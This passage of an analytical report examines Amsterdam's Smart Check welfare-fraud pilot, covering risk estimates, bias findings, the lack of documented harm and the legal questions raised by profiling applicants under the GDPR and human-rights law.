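The risk to applicants depends on how many people the model flagged, how many of them the city investigated without good reason, and what happened to those people. Only the first number is available from the pilot. On the second, Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, says that more than half of ordinary investigations of applications find no wrongdoing. The accounts by the city and the journalists don't cover what happened to the people investigated without good reason.

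The following table estimates how many people might miss their rent because of a needless investigation. It uses Bodaar's figure, rounded down to one half, and invented values for the two missing shares.

| Step | Source of the share | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications scored | Pilot | 1,582 | 1,582 | 1,582 |
| Applications flagged | Pilot, 26% | 408 | 408 | 408 |
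| Staff send the application for investigation | Missing; 25%, 50% or 100% | 102 | 204 | 408 |
| Investigators find nothing wrong | Bodaar's figure, 50% | 51 | 102 | 204 |
| The delay makes the applicant miss the rent | Missing; 2%, 10% or 20% | 1 | 10 | 41 |

The middle estimate is 1,582 × 0.26 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.10, or about 10 people. The low and high estimates differ by a factor of 40, so an assessor with only the public figures could defend almost any conclusion. All three estimates exclude people who suffered even though investigators had a good reason to visit them.

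The same missing figure prevents a comparison with the caseworkers. If they had flagged 7% of the 1,582 applications, they would have sent about 111 people to investigators. Smart Check would have led to more investigations than that if staff passed on more than 27% of its flags. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased, which suggests that staff did pass on more than 27%. The comparison is approximate because the 7% describes benefit recipients, and new applicants may differ.

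Like the hiring tool's fairness gap, the 22% doesn't measure how likely either group was to be wrongly flagged. If half the flags were wrong, as assumed earlier, the model wrongly flagged about 14% of women and 12% of men. A higher threshold could have reduced the risk to women by lowering both rates, without changing the ratio between them.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal gives an idea of how severe the worst outcome could be. Over six years, the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of benefits fraud, many of them from migrant backgrounds, with the help of an algorithm that created risk profiles. The accusations put families in debt and pushed some into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021. That alone would have given an assessor who puts severity first good reason to examine Smart Check closely. But the scandal doesn't show how probable such an outcome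 was in Amsterdam, where a flagged case went through three employees before a decision.

The city also faced a political risk. Groot Wassink told the council that it would have been very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. This risk to him and the administration ended when the city stopped the pilot, but applicants went back to whatever risk they had faced under the caseworkers.

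### Harm

There is no documented case of the pilot injuring a particular person or costing them money. The public record shows at most that staff examined 408 applications more closely because of the model, a step applicants might never have noticed. The people the city went on to investigate may well have suffered stress or late payments, since investigations often cause both, but how many did is unknown.

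The worst bias figures come from a test of the first version of the model on past applications. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as others. The city took no action against the people it flagged, so the test could not have hurt anyone. The errors were real failures and showed that the model would be dangerous in use, but they are not evidence that migrants were harmed in the pilot. The city had changed the model before the pilot, and the new version wrongly flagged Dutch people more often than others.

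Complaint figures cannot show that the pilot was harmless. In a 2024 draft letter to the council, the City of Amsterdam counted 116 complaints in 2023 about how its work and income department treated people, down from 124 the year before. It did not break these down further, and only four complaints since 2020 used the word "discrimination" in their description. The figures cover the whole department, and most applicants would not have known whether a model or a person had singled them out.

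An assessor would need to follow up the 408 applicants to find out whom the city investigated, how long each payment took, and whether anyone fell behind with bills or became ill from the stress. Comparing them with a similar group whom the model had not flagged would show how many of these problems would have occurred anyway.

The number of people harmed also depends on the definition of harm. An assessor using Guide 51 would count injuries to health and perhaps find none on record. The definition in prEN 18228 also includes interference with rights, so an assessor using it could count all 1,582 applicants as harmed, including those the model cleared.

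### Rights

The strongest opposition to Smart Check came before a test in May 2022 showed the city that the model was heavily biased. In late 2021 the city presented its plans, including an analysis of bias, to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 people that included welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the project because it affected "the fundamental rights of citizens".

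The council's first objection was that the model treated characteristics such as an applicant's age as signs of possible fraud. The objection would hold even if age predicted fraud very well, because an honest 25-year-old would still be suspected because of what other 25-year-olds had done. The city responded by removing age and some other variables.

The second objection was that the city would process too much personal data for too little gain. The council estimated that about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In the pilot, that would be about 47 out of 1,582, so the city would have profiled about 33 people for every fraudulent application. The city was also looking for honest mistakes, so it could have found more applications with errors than the 3% suggests. Even a perfectly accurate model would have needed the same data about all 1,582 people.

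Members also objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control. The city later published a description of the model and told applicants about it on the form. But elected councillors learned of the project only in the month the city planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt the city was informing them rather than asking for their vote.

Applicants could refuse to let the model process their data, and none did. This is weak evidence that they approved, because people who need money from the city may worry that refusing will look suspicious. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, which uses Smart Check as its example, describes a study in which a right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI, and they still rejected its use in welfare decisions.

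The city had carried out several impact assessments, including one on human rights, and its Personal Data Commission had approved the project. Çapkurt, the commission's vice-chair, analyses two legal questions that such a system raises. The first is whether it falls under Article 22 of the GDPR, which generally bans decisions based solely on profiling if they significantly affect a person. In a case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's highest court held that a score can itself be such a decision if the people who receive it almost always follow it. Çapkurt thinks Smart Check probably fell outside the ban because staff could disagree with it.

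That conclusion depends on what staff did in practice. If they passed on nearly every flag, the checklist would have made little difference, and Smart Check would have been more like Schufa's score. The share of flags they passed on, which is also missing from the risk estimate, is therefore important legal evidence. The Netherlands had no law that specifically allowed welfare offices to make decisions based solely on profiling, so the pilot would have been unlawful if the ban applied.

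The second question arises under the European Convention on Human Rights. Profiling easily interferes with private life, and the more serious the interference, the more precise its legal basis has to be. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the rules behind SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, because they did not fairly balance the public interest against people's privacy. The rules did not specify which facts justified treating somebody as a fraud risk, and the government did not tell people that it was processing their data. Amsterdam was much more open about Smart Check, but openness alone does not provide a legal basis or show that the profiling was necessary.

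The model's performance does matter when judging necessity. In November 2023 de Zwart advised the city to stop, arguing that Smart Check would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it to be useful enough to justify that risk. A better model might have overcome the argument about usefulness, but it would not have resolved the Participation Council's doubt that the city should profile every applicant at all.

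### Five confused sentences about Smart Check

Each sentence in the first column starts from something true or plausible about the case and draws a conclusion that needs different evidence.

| Sentence | What it confuses | Correction | Evidence the correction needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model is biased, so people were harmed." | Failure and harm | The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men in the pilot. Nobody has established how many people this harmed. | What happened to each wrongly flagged person, including delays, debts and illness, compared with similar people whom the model did not flag |
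| "A wrong flag can cost someone their home, so Smart Check was a high risk." | Hazard and risk | A wrong flag could delay a payment, and in the worst case the applicant could lose their home. The size of the risk depends on how often that happens. | The share of flags that led to an investigation, the length of the delays and the number of applicants without savings |
| "The model's flags were right as often as the caseworkers', so the risk was the same." | Failure and risk | If the model flags more people and is right equally often, more people face a needless investigation. | The number of investigations under each method, for similar applicants over the same length of time |
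| "The city removed the bias, so it respected applicants' rights." | Failure and interference with a right | The correction evened out wrongful flags by nationality in a test. The city still had to justify profiling every applicant. | A precise legal basis, proof that no less intrusive method would work, and a fair balance between the benefits and the intrusion |
| "Nobody was injured, so nobody's rights were affected." | Harm and interference with a right | The city processed 1,582 people's data to judge whether to investigate them. That can interfere with private life even if it injures nobody. | Which data the city used, whom they concerned and what the profiling revealed; a violation would also require proof that the law did not justify it |
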